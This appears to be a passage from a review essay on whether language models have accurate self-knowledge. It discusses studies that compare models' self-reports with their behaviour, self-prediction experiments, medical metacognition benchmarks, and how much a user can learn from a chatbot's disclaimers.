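If models' statements about themselves come mostly from text about AI in general, those statements should fit other models about as well as the model that makes them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this by comparing how models said they would behave with how they behaved. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted it with a score of 0.35. Each model's answers fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference of 0.02.

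Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking a model about itself. The study concludes that models have a theory of how AI behaves, but not of how they themselves behave in particular. Similarly, a patient whose therapist asks about her symptoms might recite the list from a leaflet on head injury. Much of the list would be right, because patients with similar injuries share many difficulties.

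Other models' answers may have had an advantage partly because of averaging. If the researchers averaged the answers of several models, random errors would partly cancel out, making the group's prediction more accurate than a single model's. The difference of 0.02 is better evidence against self-reports because it shows how little of a model's self-description is specific to that model. Larger models' self-reports were also no more accurate than smaller models', so greater general ability doesn't seem to solve the problem.

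*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave models a questionnaire about their own style and compared the answers of nine of them with people's ratings. On every trait except verbosity, the models' self-descriptions were either unrelated to the ratings or negatively correlated with them. All 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves. Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the traits concern style more than ability. But like the findings of *Strangers to Themselves*, these results suggest that a model's self-description may mainly reflect what an assistant is supposed to be like.

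### Predicting one's own words

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion. The π stands for a model's policy, the probabilities it assigns to each possible continuation of a text. The researchers asked models to predict features of their own output without reasoning first, then asked other models to predict the same features of that output.

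In one task, a model had to name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question. The ten models in the results were right 38 to 60 per cent of the time. In a second task, a model saw a text it had written and had to pick the prompt that had produced it from a set of paraphrases. In a third, a model wrote clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

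Some of the tasks are weak tests. Nearly every model got more than 90 per cent of the secret words, which leaves little room for differences between models. In the paraphrase task, nine of the ten models scored between 36 and 47 per cent. If they chose among three prompts, as in the published instructions, they would have scored about 33 per cent by guessing.

The remaining task used 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. The researchers recorded the probabilities a model gave to the options after reasoning at length. They then asked it, without reasoning, either to solve the dilemma or to predict what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its own later decisions.

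Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests another explanation. When the model was asked for a prediction, its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma, and this change accounted for about 24 per cent of the shift in its answer. The researchers conjecture that wider attention leads to more careful analysis. If so, the request may simply have improved the model's judgement of the dilemma. The model would then need no access to its own future choice to move closer to the conclusion it would reach by reasoning.

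*Me, Myself, and π* and *Strangers to Themselves* can both be right, because they study different things. Naphade and colleagues study a model's response to the prompt it is processing, which corresponds to Toglia and Kirk's online awareness. A model's description of how it tends to behave corresponds to general awareness, and models may well be worse at it. Neither study measures whether a model can state its limits correctly. Naphade and colleagues call statements such as "I am bad at names" weight introspection and leave them for later work.

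### Missing knowledge in medicine

Medical questions test this more directly because researchers can score both a model's answer and its statement about that answer. Griot and colleagues (2025) used the MetaMedQA benchmark to argue that language models lack the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning requires. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define metacognition as the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance.

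*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) objects that this capacity has several parts, and that a model may be stronger in some than in others. It reanalyses the benchmark with two OpenAI models, an older small one and a recent large one. For each of 1,373 questions, the model gave an answer, a confidence level and a judgement on whether it needed more information. Some questions had no correct option, and others had no answer at all.

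| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's stated confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right, so a blanket claim that language models lack metacognition is hard to defend. But the model overlooked nearly a third of the missing answers and 44 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was also high, so a doctor who relied on stated confidence alone would miss many of these errors.

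The figures don't show that the abilities vary independently, because GPT-5.5 did better on every measure. Poor medical knowledge can also look like poor self-knowledge, because a model needs enough of that medical knowledge to reject every option before it can detect that the right diagnosis is missing. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* controls for this by removing the correct option only from questions that the model had already answered correctly. A model that then picks a wrong option had the relevant fact, or had at least memorised the answer, but failed to use it.

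People are not very good at judging their own accuracy either. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* asked people and chatbots factual questions whose answers they could not look up, and recorded their confidence before and after they answered. People and chatbots were overconfident both times, except that Claude Sonnet was underconfident beforehand. Most chatbots' average estimates were closer to their actual scores than people's were, but neither people nor chatbots were much better than chance at telling which of their answers were right. People became better calibrated after answering, while all but one of the chatbots became worse.

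### What agreement and disagreement can mean

When a model says that it is bad at arithmetic and then calls a calculator, training is a simpler explanation for the match than self-knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the spec, listed expressing uncertainty, asking clarifying questions and using the right tool together as default behaviours. If a developer trains all of these on the same kinds of prompt, the model's words will match its actions in those cases, however competent it actually is.

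An experiment by Naphade and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. The training included no self-description, but afterwards the model was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" The researchers restricted its output to the 50 words used in training, so it could answer correctly by producing the trained word again. Training a model to do something can therefore lead it to describe that behavior correctly, without a separate process of self-examination.

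Agreement between a stated limitation and an action within one reply is weaker evidence still, because each token depends on the text before it. Cheng and colleagues found that writing an assessment first changed many tool calls. In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models made choices consistent with the odds they had just stated. The written estimates were often wrong in both studies.

The script explanation also has a weakness, because a script can be accurate. If developers build the training examples from the model's own test results, as in *R-Tuning*, both the disclaimer and the calculator call contain information about the model. Their agreement with each other doesn't show this, so it has to be checked by comparing them with the model's successes and failures.

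Disagreement between what a system says about its limits and what it does seems more revealing than agreement, since a single script should not produce it. Some patients deny a paralysis yet work around it, which suggests that speech and action can draw on different information. The same may be true of language models. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence and answer probabilities each provided information the other did not about whether a model would abstain.

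Even so, a mismatch could have several ordinary causes. An operator's instruction may affect a model's statements but not its actions, as with Fred. The statement may be about arithmetic in general, while the action is answering 21 + 59, which the model can do. Or the model may give a 30 per cent chance of error and answer anyway because errors do little harm. Before attributing a mismatch to separate sources of information, researchers need to compare a statement and an action that concern the same item, in the same circumstances, with the same consequences for error.

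Researchers could then change how the model is described without changing its ability. One system prompt would say that the model's arithmetic is unreliable, and another that it is excellent. In separate conversations, the researchers would ask the model about its arithmetic and give it sums with a calculator available. If the description changed both the model's statements and its calculator calls, both would depend on a source that has little to do with competence. If only the statements changed, and the calls still followed the model's errors, the calls would be based on better information than the statements. Training the model on records of its own behaviour would be a less clean method, because *Strangers to Themselves* found that such training also changes the behaviour.

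### What a user can infer from a disclaimer

A disclaimer is informative to the extent that it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. In terms of odds (the chance of an error divided by the chance of a right answer),

odds after the disclaimer = odds before × (share of wrong answers with it / share of right answers with it).

A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is true, but when it appears under every reply, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong.

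The nursing examination shows that a rarer signal can be informative. Together, the four chatbots gave 724 right answers and 224 wrong ones, an error rate of 24 per cent. If any confidence below 8 counts as a disclaimer, they attached one to 18 wrong answers (8.0 per cent) and 10 right ones (1.4 per cent), a ratio of 5.8. Of the 28 answers with a disclaimer, 64 per cent were wrong, though this is a small sample.

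Answers without a disclaimer were only slightly more reliable than average. Of the 920 answers given with high confidence, 206 were wrong (22.4 per cent), compared with 23.6 per cent of all answers. A nurse who checked only the answers with a disclaimer would have missed 206 of the 224 errors. At least with these chatbots, a specific expression of doubt was a good reason to check an answer, but confident answers needed checking too.

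A disclaimer is also poor evidence of what the system will do next. A chatbot that writes that it is unreliable at arithmetic may still not use a calculator, but the user can check the record for a calculator call. If it writes that it can't search the web, the user can test this better by asking it to search anyway, or by looking for a search setting in the product, than by asking it again what it can do.
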